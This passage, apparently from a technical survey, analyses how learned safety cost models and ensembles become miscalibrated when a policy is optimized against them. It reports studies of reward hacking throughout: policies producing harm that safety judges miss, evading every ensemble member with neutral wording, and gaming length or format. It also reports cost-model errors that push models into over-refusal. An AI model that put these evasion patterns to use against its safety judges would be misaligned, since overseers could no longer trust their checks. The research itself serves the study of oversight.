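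In the two-kinds example, a small difference in reward can be enough to raise the odds of the second kind from 1:9 to 4:1, a factor of 36. At the optimum, this takes a reward advantage of $\beta\log 36\approx3.6\beta$. Dai and colleagues set $\beta=0.1$ and attached half of the penalty to the reward and half to the cost, so its total strength is $\beta(1+\lambda)/2$, or 0.1 when $\lambda=1$. The required advantage is then 0.36, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that raters find the second kind more helpful in only 59% of comparisons. Training normally stops before this optimum, so the actual shift would be smaller.

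Selection can do the same without any training. If a reward model always ranks the second kind of response higher, sampling 15 responses and keeping the one it ranks highest yields the second kind 79% of the time.

### Calibration within subgroups

The example has a remedy if someone can tell the two kinds apart. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group $g$ in a chosen collection, as well as overall:

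$$\Pr\big(\text{harmful}\mid q=p,\;(x,y)\in g\big)=p\quad\text{for every } p \text{ and every } g .$$

The usual procedure searches the labelled data for a combination of group and score where the average prediction differs from the share of harmful labels. It shifts the predictions there to match the labels and repeats until no large gap remains. Each shift lowers the squared error, so the process eventually ends. In the example, it would change the predictions to 2% and 32%, giving the correct estimate of 26% for the new policy.

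Multicalibration protects against any shift that depends only on the score and on membership of the chosen groups. If the groups are medical, legal and chemical questions, a policy can shift from one topic to another without making the model miscalibrated. But if training favours responses that hide a dangerous step inside a long answer, and no group captures that feature, the covariance within each group can still be large. Engineers choose the groups before they know which features training will favour.

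Checking calibration within groups also takes many labels. Checking a predicted rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500. With 50 groups and five score levels, there are 250 combinations, which would need about 375,000 labels if the groups don't overlap and every combination needs that precision. A group that the reference policy almost never produces gets almost no labels, although it may become common as the policy is optimized.

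### Experiments on reward models

Most experiments on optimizing against a learned score use reward models, which predict preferences and have no safety limit. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established the usual design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these pairs. They then optimized policies against the proxies and measured the gold score.

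The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. Best-of-$n$ samples $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of its peak under the first formula, and at about 7.4 times under the second.

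Gao and colleagues also applied temperature scaling to the proxies after the experiments, rescaling their logits to minimize log loss on held-out soft labels. The gap between proxy and gold scores remained. This result is the closest experimental counterpart to the argument that no temperature can fix a shift caused by the policy.

Random error in the proxy explains only part of the effect. If the proxy score equals the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both are normally distributed, then selecting items with high proxy scores raises the gold score by a fraction

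$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

of the apparent gain. With variances of 4 and 1, that is 80%. The gold score would fall short of the proxy's prediction but would never decline. Since it did decline, the proxies must have had errors of another kind, such as large errors in responses that were rare at first.

Larger proxies and more training data improved the gold score. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

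These results don't transfer directly to a safety constraint. Once the average predicted cost is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls and training stops pushing the cost down, whereas training against a reward model pushes the predicted reward up throughout. But constrained training still optimizes the policy for reward, and the covariance formula shows that this can be enough to create an error.

### Experiments on safety judges

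The most direct test on a safety model is *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026), which studies Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. The paper first tested Jev on human-labelled responses from WildGuardTest, where its ECE was 0.014, far lower than in most guard audits. Jev still passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses as safe with at least 93% confidence, and it flagged no harmless responses as harmful at that confidence. These misses are compatible with a low ECE, because even with perfect calibration, 5% of the responses scored at 5% would be harmful.

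They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps. On harmful prompts, the reward was one minus the judge's probability of harm. A separate guard model, Qwen3Guard, judged all 76,800 responses from each run. Lee and colleagues measured confidently passed harm both as a fraction of all responses to harmful prompts and as a fraction of all remaining harm, and compared the first 50 steps with the second half of training.

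In all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, the amount of harm the judge missed fell, significantly in seven. The share of harmful responses it missed rose in most runs. For example, if 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful at first and the judge misses 10, and later 20 of 1,000 are harmful and it misses 5, the amount missed has halved but the share missed has risen from 10% to 25%. The policy is safer, but the judge is less useful for finding the harm that remains.

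The result changed when Lee and colleagues used a different reward. With a reward of 1 for any probability below 50% and 0 otherwise, which they tested only with Llama, the amount of passed harm rose significantly in both runs. With the guard model WildGuard as the reward, the amount rose significantly in one of two runs, as measured by a second reference judge. Two runs per condition are too few to explain the differences, but they show that a policy can produce more of the harm that its judge misses.

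The measurements depend heavily on the reference judge. In an audit of responses from the last 50 steps, human annotators agreed with the reference judge on only 13.3% of the passed responses it had flagged as harmful. The reported amounts of passed harm are therefore probably too high, and the audit can't confirm the trend because it covers only the end of training. Human annotators did find 10 confident misses, and no language-model judge caught more than one of them.

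The design was also an easier test than constrained training for helpfulness, because the reward on harmful prompts came only from a safety judge. The policy therefore had no separate incentive to choose the more helpful of two responses with equal scores. If the judge is calibrated for each prompt, the covariance formula predicts a small error in this case, which fits the results for Jev's probability.

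Errors in a cost model can also make a policy too cautious. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models that must decide whether to answer or refuse a question about an image. The models' main failures include refusing harmless requests and inventing visual evidence for a correct decision. A cost model that overestimates the harm of ordinary answers would encourage these refusals.

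### Fewer violations to learn from

If training succeeds, harmful examples become scarce, which makes it harder to keep a safety estimate accurate. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, study this problem in simulated control tasks. Their estimate is a kind of cost critic, a learned prediction of future cost under a policy. It isn't trained on human labels. For a state $x$ it predicts

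$$F^{\pi}(x)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\gamma^{N}\big],$$

where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation and $\gamma$ is a discount below 1. The value is 1 if the state is already a violation and near 0 if a violation is far off.

They bound the expected relative error of an estimate from $K$ sampled trajectories by

$$\frac{|\ln\gamma|\,\sigma_N}{\sqrt K}+\frac{(\ln\gamma)^2\sigma_N^2}{\gamma^{\mu_N}},$$

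where $\mu_N$ and $\sigma_N$ are the mean and standard deviation of $N$. A safer policy takes longer to reach a violation, and under their assumptions the time also varies more, so the bound grows. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $K=100$, a mean of 50 steps and a standard deviation of 20 give a bound of 9%. Multiplying both by four gives 490%.

A growing upper bound doesn't prove that the error itself grows. This bound is loose because its second term doesn't shrink with more trajectories, even though an average of independent trajectories converges to the true value. The experiments are better evidence. In nearly all of 14 simulated environments, violations made up less than 1% of the samples that the standard version of the algorithm stored late in training, and its cost continued to spike.

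Their remedy, feasible dual policy iteration, trains a second policy to cause violations while a KL limit keeps it close to the first. When more than 95% of recent states look safe, the second policy collects half of the samples. The algorithm weights the second policy's samples by the product of the action-probability ratios leading to each state, so that they represent the first policy. The KL limit keeps these weights from collapsing to zero.

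In most environments, this produced about ten times as many violating samples for the same total number of samples. In the four environments where Yang and colleagues compared estimation errors, the errors clustered more tightly around zero. Across all 14 environments, the method had the lowest average cost of the nine algorithms and almost the highest reward. The method suits simulators, where a deliberate crash does no damage.

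Label-trained cost models face a similar shortage of harmful examples. At the harm rates raters found in Safe RLHF, 1,000 new responses from the model before safety training would include about 530 harmful ones, compared with about 25 from the final model. From the second round on, researchers wrote prompts to attack the latest model, partly because it already handled most of the existing safety prompts. These prompts serve the same purpose as the second policy in the control tasks, but they have no known density ratio. Their labels help the cost model recognize harm, but can't by themselves show how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

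### Limiting the shift

A KL penalty or limit keeps the new policy near the data on which the cost model is calibrated. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, although they caution that this may depend on their training settings.

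KL divergence is also a crude measure of danger. If the responses within each kind keep their relative frequencies, the shift in the two-kinds example has a divergence of only 1.36 nats, compared with about 6 for Gao and colleagues' best-of-1,000 sampling. They note that a well-targeted change with a small KL divergence can alter behaviour a great deal, while a change with a large divergence may have no effect on reward.

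A limit does provide a guarantee, but a weak one. If the reference policy's harm rate is 5% and the divergence is at most $K$, any new harm rate $h$ must satisfy

$$h\log\frac{h}{0.05}+(1-h)\log\frac{1-h}{0.95}\le K ,$$

regardless of the cost model. A budget of 0.01 nats allows a harm rate of up to 8.4%, a budget of 0.1 allows 17%, and a budget of 1.36 allows 66%. Training within a budget small enough to be reassuring would hardly change the policy.

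The best divergence budget depends on how good the learned score is. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a theoretical study of reward models, treats the divergence at which the gold reward peaks as a function of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. A budget copied from another project could therefore be too loose for a cost model trained on fewer labels.

Importance weighting corrects for the shift. The engineer keeps the labels from the reference policy but multiplies each item's log loss by its density ratio $w$ when refitting the calibration. If the fit includes an offset, the weighted average prediction then matches the weighted share of harmful labels. In the two-kinds example, this gives the correct 26%. A language model assigns a probability to every response, so the ratio is easy to compute.

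The difficulty is variance, because a few heavily weighted items can dominate the result. As a rule of thumb, $n$ weighted labels are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2]}$$

ordinary ones. In the example the denominator is 6.4, so 1,500 labels are worth about 230. If the logarithm of the ratio is normally distributed, the denominator equals $e^{2K}$ for a divergence of $K$ nats. At 5 nats, about 22,000 old labels are worth one new one. Importance weighting is therefore useful for small policy updates but hopeless for comparing the start and end of a long training run.

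### Fresh labels

Labelling the current policy's responses and refitting the model on them makes that policy the new reference policy. All density ratios return to 1, and the error starts again from zero if the refitted model is calibrated. Recalibration alone may still not improve the policy. In the two-kinds example, refitting an offset raises both predictions to 26%. This raises $\lambda$, but the penalty is the same for both kinds, so it can't move the policy back towards the safer one.

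Retraining the cost model on responses from the new policy gives it a much better chance of learning what distinguishes harmful responses of the second kind from harmless ones, because the new data contain more of the harm it missed. Of 1,000 responses from the original policy, about 100 are of the second kind, and 32 of those are harmful. Of 1,000 from the new policy, about 800 are of the second kind, and 256 of those are harmful.

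Dai and colleagues followed this approach in their three rounds, collecting labels for three to six responses per prompt from the latest policy. The successive cost models classified 95.62%, 84.54% and 85.88% of test responses correctly. Each model was tested on data from its own round, so the drop after the first round may mean only that later responses were harder to classify. The drop still shows that accuracy in the first round did not predict accuracy on later data.

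Repeated relabelling has been tested more closely on reward models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds with a gold model as the rater. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. In the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in every variant.

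The two choices that helped most were training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds, instead of only the latest, and restarting the policy from its original version each round. Continuing from the previous round's policy was less reliable, and that policy did not recover after it overoptimized in the second round. When a policy has narrowed to a few kinds of response, the next reward model has little variety to learn from.

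Dai and colleagues started each round from the previous round's policy and measured the KL penalty from that policy, so the total distance from the original policy could grow each round. Their penalty coefficient was 0.1, compared with 0.0001 for Wolf and colleagues, and they added the red-team prompts. The coefficients apply to rewards on different scales, but the stronger penalty may help explain why human raters still found fewer harmful responses at the end. Dai and colleagues also trained a cost model on data from all three rounds, but used it only for evaluation.

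Relabelling always lags behind the policy. The last round's labels are for outputs from the policy at the start of that round, and training then changes the policy again, so measuring the final harm rate requires a separate audit with human labels.

Labels are more useful if engineers choose well which outputs to send to raters. Chirra and colleagues choose by novelty in their control tasks. They multiply each state by a random matrix and keep only the signs of the results as a code, so similar states get the same code. A state counts as new if its code has never appeared in the labelled data. As the policy stabilizes, new codes become rare and the queries stop automatically.

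The method used about 1,950 queries on average and led to better policies than random selection or selection by the classifier's own uncertainty, which each had a budget of 2,000 queries. The comparison used three random seeds. A script with access to the true cost gave the feedback, so the comparison doesn't test how the method handles human mistakes.

Checking for novelty finds responses that the reference policy never gave, for which the density ratio is undefined, but it can miss a shift among familiar responses. The second kind of response in the example makes up a tenth of the original labels, so it would never count as new, however common it became. In text, almost every long response is new word for word, so the result also depends on how coarsely the codes group responses. For language models, engineers could instead use the density ratio to find groups of responses that have become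 much more common since the last round of labeling, and send samples of those to raters first.

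## Does ensemble disagreement reveal a cost model's errors?

Raters can label only a small part of what a policy produces, so it helps to know which responses the cost model is most likely to get wrong. A common way to find them is to train several cost models, called an ensemble, and see where their predictions differ. If two members give the same response different probabilities of harm, at least one is wrong. But the members can also all be wrong about a response while agreeing on it, and a policy trained against them may learn to produce more of those responses.

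### Building an ensemble

Training the same network twice on the same data in the same order gives the same model, so something has to vary between members.

| What varies | How the members come to differ | What they still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Starting values of the output layer, order of the training examples | Base model, all labels |
| Training data | Each member trains on its own random resample | Base model, raters and their habits |
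| Base model | Each member starts from a separate pretraining run or another model family | Labels, much of the pretraining text |
| Output head | Several output layers sit on one network | Everything below the output layer |

Engineers often vary both the initial weights and the training data across ensemble members. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) gave each member a new output layer and a random half of the data, with each example counted twice.

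Separate heads on a shared model require the least compute. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) puts ten reward heads on one 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and trains only 20,480 parameters in total. Each head weights the same 2,048 features differently, so if those features are identical for a harmful and a harmless response, no head can separate the two. This limitation may be less serious in practice. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a reward model with three heads held up about as well under optimization as three separate models. However, *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensemble members with their own small sets of adapter weights throughout the network resisted reward hacking better than members with only their own heads.

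The ensembles that take the most compute combine members from different model families. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark, drew its ensemble of evaluators from guard models such as Llama Guard and WildGuard and from general-purpose language models. Members of such an ensemble can disagree because they define harm differently. A guard model with a narrow safety policy, such as ShieldGemma, can differ from a cost model trained on BeaverTails even when neither is uncertain. The spread of predictions is a useful measure of epistemic uncertainty only if the members share a definition of harm and each has been calibrated on the same held-out labels.

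Models trained only on rankings have a further problem, because each can add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that this makes the median or minimum across members meaningless, so they added a small penalty that pulls the scores of each pair towards zero. Models trained on labels for single items don't need this penalty, and the classification terms in the Safe RLHF loss should also make it unnecessary.

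### Splitting the uncertainty

Suppose $M$ members give a response the probabilities of harm $p_1,\dots,p_M$, with average $\bar p$. The entropy of a prediction,

$$H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p),$$

is 0 when the prediction is 0% or 100% and largest at 50%. The entropy of the average splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p)=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,\bar p)}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

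The average entropy of the members is the uncertainty that remains, on average, if one picks a member and trusts its prediction. The other part is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, which is how much one would learn about the label, on average, by finding out which member is right. The mutual information is zero exactly when all members give the same probability.

Take five members that predict 2%, 3%, 2%, 5% and 60%, and compare them with five that all predict 14.4%:

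| Quantity | Members split | Members agree |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| Standard deviation | 23 points | 0 |
| Total entropy (nats) | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Average member entropy | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Mutual information | 0.17 | 0 |

A limit on the average probability treats the two cases alike, but they need different responses from an engineer. In the split case, one member has either detected something the other four missed, such as a dangerous step in the middle of a long answer, or reacted to a harmless phrase. A few human labels would probably show which. In the other case, the members all predict that about one rater in seven would object, and if that is right, more labels won't change the prediction.

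In the split case, the estimate also depends on the averaging method. Averaging the five costs (the logits) gives −2.76, or a 6% probability of harm, which is less than half the 14.4% from averaging the probabilities. The median is 3%.

The measure of disagreement matters too, especially for rare harms. Two members that predict 0.1% and 2% differ by a factor of twenty but only 1.9 percentage points, whereas two that predict 40% and 60% differ by 20 points. Ranking responses by the standard deviation of the probabilities therefore sends the second kind to raters first. Using logits reverses the order, because the gaps become 3.0 and 0.8, but it also exaggerates the differences between very safe responses.

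The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are only as reliable as the ensemble members. If all five predict 14.4% because none was trained on a response like this one, the formula counts the uncertainty from that missing training data as aleatoric.

### Ensembles in control tasks

Robotics researchers make a similar split, but usually for dynamics models, which predict the next state. In *Mind the Uncertainty* (Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues, 2023), each network in an ensemble predicts a range of next states. The average width of these ranges measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance between the networks' predictions measures epistemic uncertainty. The planner avoids aleatoric uncertainty and seeks out epistemic uncertainty in order to explore, while a separate rule limits the chance of entering an unsafe region. The engineer specifies that region in advance, so the method has no learned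 cost whose uncertainty could be measured.

Some designs learn the cost and still leave its uncertainty out. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, study simulated robots that get only a signal of 1 when they violate a constraint and 0 otherwise. They train $B$ neural networks to predict the next state and one classifier, built from decision trees, to predict violations. The estimated cost of a plan is

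$$\sum_t \beta^t \max_{b}\, c\big(s^{b}_{t+1}\big),$$

where $s^{b}_{t+1}$ is the state that network $b$ predicts, $c$ is the classifier's output and $\beta$ is a discount. A plan counts as safe only if none of the predicted futures contains a violation. But the same classifier checks all of them. If it has never seen a certain kind of hazard and calls it safe, adding more dynamics networks won't help. The trees inside the classifier don't serve as an ensemble in the relevant sense either, because training fits each tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and they add up to a single prediction.

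They reasonably chose trees because violations are rare in the data, so a neural classifier can reach high accuracy by calling everything safe. This argument concerns accuracy and doesn't address how to tell when a prediction is little better than a guess.

### Ensembles against overoptimization

The early experiments on language models used reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, adopted Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters. They trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and in some runs flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They then optimized a policy against the ensemble's average score, its lowest score, or its average minus a multiple of the variance.

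In best-of-$n$ sampling with $n$ up to 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score over a single reward model's by as much as 30% with clean labels and by 70% to 75% with noisy ones. Neither cautious rule let the gold score fall, but the plain average did when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but stopped it only with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times larger, which considerably reduced performance. An ensemble of four or five reward models was enough.

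Their variance measurements bear more directly on whether disagreement reveals errors. When they trained a policy against the average of the noisy models, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold, because optimization pushed the policy towards responses that some members overrated and others did not. When training penalized this variance, it grew by only about 20%. This is the hoped-for result, but it can't show that the remaining responses were scored correctly, since the policy was under pressure to find responses on which the members agree.

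Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less encouraging conclusion with human labels. They pretrained five T5 language models with different seeds at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out data from the training distribution, the 25 models had nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. But on two of the tasks, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Training a policy against one of the models made their rankings diverge further.

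On a summarization task, they compared the best-of-$n$ choices with the outputs of the unoptimized policy, using a larger reward model as the judge:

| Reward model (3 billion parameters) | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model, average | 85.3% |
| Five members, different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five members, different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs reduced reward hacking more than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, but neither kind eliminated it. After training against an ensemble for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers were in list format, compared with roughly 8% in the human preference data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of the summaries. In each case the policy had found a feature that all the members rewarded.

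One of the three tasks is closer in form to a cost model, because its reward models were classifiers trained on labels for single items. The labels marked whether one text follows from another, and the policy had to write summaries that were faithful to the source. Ensembles gained little on this task, and different pretraining seeds gave hardly any advantage. The policies wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong. I expect a harm classifier to have the same weakness, since a short, vague answer is an easy way to get a low cost.

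### Why members can agree and be wrong

Shared labels are the simplest reason ensemble members make the same error. In the earlier example of mislabelling, rater mistakes turned a true 2% into a prediction of 6.5%, and every member trained on those labels would converge to the same 6.5%. More data removes the disagreement but not the error, and resampling doesn't help because each resample contains the same kinds of mistake.

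Ensemble members that share a pretrained base model start with the same internal description of a text, and fine-tuning on a modest number of labels changes it only a little. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the responses that one reward model scored highest also scored highly under other models from the same pretraining run, but much lower under models from other runs.

Ensemble members can also share shortcuts, such as the oversensitivity to trigger words that Pandit and colleagues report in the Safe RLHF cost model. If such words predict the labels well, they do so in every resample and for every seed, so all members will probably learn to rely on them. A policy that describes a dangerous procedure in neutral language could then get a low cost from every member.

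Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this into formulas. Suppose the errors of $J$ members have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, and the members have no constant offsets from one another. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{error of the average})=\sigma^2\Big(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\Big),\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}]=\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho),$$

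where disagreement is the variance between the members' scores for one response. For five members, in units of $\sigma^2$:

| Correlation of errors | Error left in the average | Disagreement | Equivalent number of independent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

The ensemble's error and its members' disagreement always add up to 1, the members' average error. Disagreement measures the part of the members' error that averaging removes, so an ensemble whose members make highly correlated errors looks the most certain but has the most error left.

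No statistic computed from the ensemble's scores alone can detect an error that all members share. Each score is the true value plus that member's error. If the true value were higher by some amount and every member's error lower by the same amount, the scores would be unchanged. Afrin and Shihab conclude that detecting a shared error requires outside evidence, such as human labels, or further assumptions about the errors.

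*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language models acting as judges on a language-inference task, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole set. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. Replacing an ensemble's weak members with strong ones may therefore make its disagreement less informative, even as it makes the ensemble more accurate.

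The closest evidence on safety models comes from Lee and colleagues. Of the 30 harmful responses that the commercial judge Jev confidently passed as safe, Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 and WildGuard missed 16. If the errors were independent, Llama Guard 3 would have missed about three. The sample is small, but the excess is large, and these are separately developed products rather than five copies of one model with different seeds. Still, comparing Jev with either guard could have drawn attention to about half of the misses.

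Ensembles can help even when their members' errors are correlated. Afrin and Shihab tested every combination of five reward models on mathematics problems with known answers, using each combination to choose among 32 attempts per problem. The full ensemble chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and it overestimated the quality of its choices less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores reliably led to better choices than a plain average. The model that wrote the attempts had a success rate of only 3%, so the comparison rests on few correct answers.

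### Does disagreement predict error?

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* measured the variance across its ensemble's ten heads on four sets of responses, including one on safety, and took it as a sign of real variation in what the heads had learned. Such variance can help find a cost model's mistakes only if it is larger on the responses the model gets wrong.

Gleave and Irving tested whether ensemble disagreement tracks error in reward models for summaries. They trained one model on all the human comparisons and treated its probabilities as the truth, then trained ensembles on labels sampled from it. The rank correlation between the variance across members and the ensemble's error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, which they describe as explaining about 13% of the variation in error. Randomly resampling the data made no significant difference. When they used disagreement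 to choose which 4,096 comparisons people should label, the resulting model was no more accurate than one trained on a random choice.

The average predictions of their models were nevertheless well calibrated against human labels, so a good reliability diagram doesn't imply that disagreement will point to the errors. They suspected that the members were too similar because all came from one pretrained model, and later results from Eisenstein and colleagues fit that explanation. For a different task, scoring reasoning steps, *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) found that disagreement between heads and the prediction's own uncertainty complemented each other in choosing what to label. The value of disagreement seems to depend a good deal on the task.

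Whether disagreement reveals errors also depends on how far the inputs are from the training data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) examines five models of a simulated environment that differ only in their seeds. The rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.68 on behaviour like that of the task policy and 0.03 on random behaviour. These models predict dynamics rather than cost, but the pattern is worrying for a cost model because policy optimization moves the policy's outputs away from the labelled data. Combining disagreement with a score for how close an input is to the training data ranked the errors better than disagreement alone.

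An ensemble therefore needs testing on the outputs of the optimized policy. Raters label a random sample of these outputs without seeing the scores. The engineer then groups the sample by level of disagreement and compares the average prediction in each group with the share labelled harmful. A single label isn't enough to measure the error of a prediction. If a response has a 50% chance of being labelled harmful, even a perfect prediction will be 50 percentage points away from the label it gets.

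Here is an invented case with 1,000 responses, in which two ensembles make the same predictions:

| Group | Average prediction | Harmful, ensemble A | Harmful, ensemble B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 with low disagreement | 3% | 3% | 8% |
| 200 with high disagreement | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| All 1,000 | 4.4% | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Both ensembles predict 44 harmful responses, but there are 84. For ensemble A, the 40 unexpected ones are all in the high-disagreement group, so raters would find them by reviewing that group. For ensemble B, they are all in the low-disagreement group, so a review guided by disagreement would miss them. Only labels from the low-disagreement group distinguish the two ensembles, and a team saving on labels is most tempted to skip that group.

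Ensemble members also tend to disagree more when their average prediction is near 50%, so disagreement can seem to predict error when it only reflects that average. Comparing responses with similar average predictions avoids this. The test needs repeating after further training, particularly if training penalized disagreement, since that removes the errors on which members differ but leaves the ones they share.

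Using a language model in place of the raters is risky. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise in the reference scores looks exactly like an error that all ensemble members share, and does not affect their disagreement. Two references with unrelated errors would allow a correction, but such pairs are hard to find. When Afrin and Shihab tried two reward models from different families as references, the two had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

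If labelled errors are available, an engineer can also train a model to predict errors directly, as *CorrectGuard* does for guard models. Language models with labelled examples in their prompts were 10 to 26 percentage points better at judging whether a guard's decision was correct than a baseline that trusts every decision. A small network using numerical summaries of the text beat the same baseline by 14 points for Granite Guardian but only 1 point for GPT-OSS. These predictors generally added less when the guard was more accurate.

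## What does a Bayesian posterior over costs add?

An ensemble gives a few cost functions that fit the labels. Bayesian inference considers every cost function in a chosen family and weights each by how well it explains the labels, so an ensemble is at best a rough sample of them. Bayesian inference also gives each logit a variance and adjusts the predicted probability of harm accordingly. For responses unlike any that raters have labelled, the variance and the adjusted probability come mostly from assumptions that engineers made before collecting labels.

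### From prior to prediction

The prior is a probability distribution over cost functions that describes what engineers believe before seeing any labels. The posterior is that distribution updated on the labels. The posterior predictive probability is the predicted probability of harm, averaged over the posterior.

The simplest case is a single kind of response with an unknown harm rate. A convenient prior is the Beta distribution over values from 0 to 1, whose two parameters act like counts of harmful and harmless labels. With counts of 1 and 9, the average harm rate is 10%, and there is a 5% chance that the true rate is above 28%. Three harmless labels raise the second count to 12, which lowers the average to 7.7% and the 95% upper limit to 22%. After 300 harmless labels, the average is 0.3% and the upper limit is about 1%.

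A cost model has weights $\theta$ in place of a single rate. For items $x_i$ with labels $h_i$ (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\theta\mid D)\;\propto\;p(\theta)\prod_i \sigma(C_\theta(x_i))^{h_i}\,\big(1-\sigma(C_\theta(x_i))\big)^{1-h_i},$$

and the posterior predictive probability for a new item $x$ is

$$\Pr(\text{harmful}\mid x,D)=\int \sigma(C_\theta(x))\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta .$$

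Neither expression has an exact solution for a neural network, so engineers approximate both.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. The cheapest version treats only the last layer as uncertain. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of features that the rest of the network computes, the logit is $w^\top\phi(x)$, and the procedure has four steps:

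1. Train the cost model with cross-entropy and weight decay, which is equivalent to a normal prior with mean 0 and some variance $s^2$ on each weight. The result is the best fit $\hat w$.
2. Compute the curvature of the loss there, $H=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top+I/s^2$, where $p_i$ is the prediction for training item $i$. The inverse $H^{-1}$ is the covariance of the weights.
3. For a new item, compute the mean logit $m=\hat w^\top\phi(x)$ and its variance $v=\phi(x)^\top H^{-1}\phi(x)$.
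4. Average the logistic function over a normal distribution with that mean and variance.

The labels precisely determine the weight along a direction in feature space that many training items share, because the curvature there is high. Only the prior constrains the weight along a direction that no training item covers. Items with a predicted probability $p$ near 0% or 100% add little curvature because $p(1-p)$ is small. A hundred items predicted at 1.8% add about as much as seven predicted at 50%.

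The average in the last step has a convenient approximation, which Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, take from earlier work:

$$\Pr(\text{harmful}\mid x,D)\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right).$$

It works because the cumulative normal distribution has nearly the same S-shape as the logistic function and an exact average.

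To apply the formula to the first section's example of household chemicals, suppose raters have labelled 10,000 English answers and found 1.8% harmful, but have labelled none in Swahili. The last layer has one feature that is always 1 and another that is 1 only for Swahili. The English labels give the first weight a posterior mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 0.08. They don't affect the second weight, which keeps its prior mean of 0 and standard deviation of, say, 3. The logit for a Swahili answer therefore has a mean of −4, as it does for an English one, but a standard deviation of about 3 instead of 0.08.

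| Standard deviation of a logit of −4 | Formula | Exact average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 7.6% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 12.6% |

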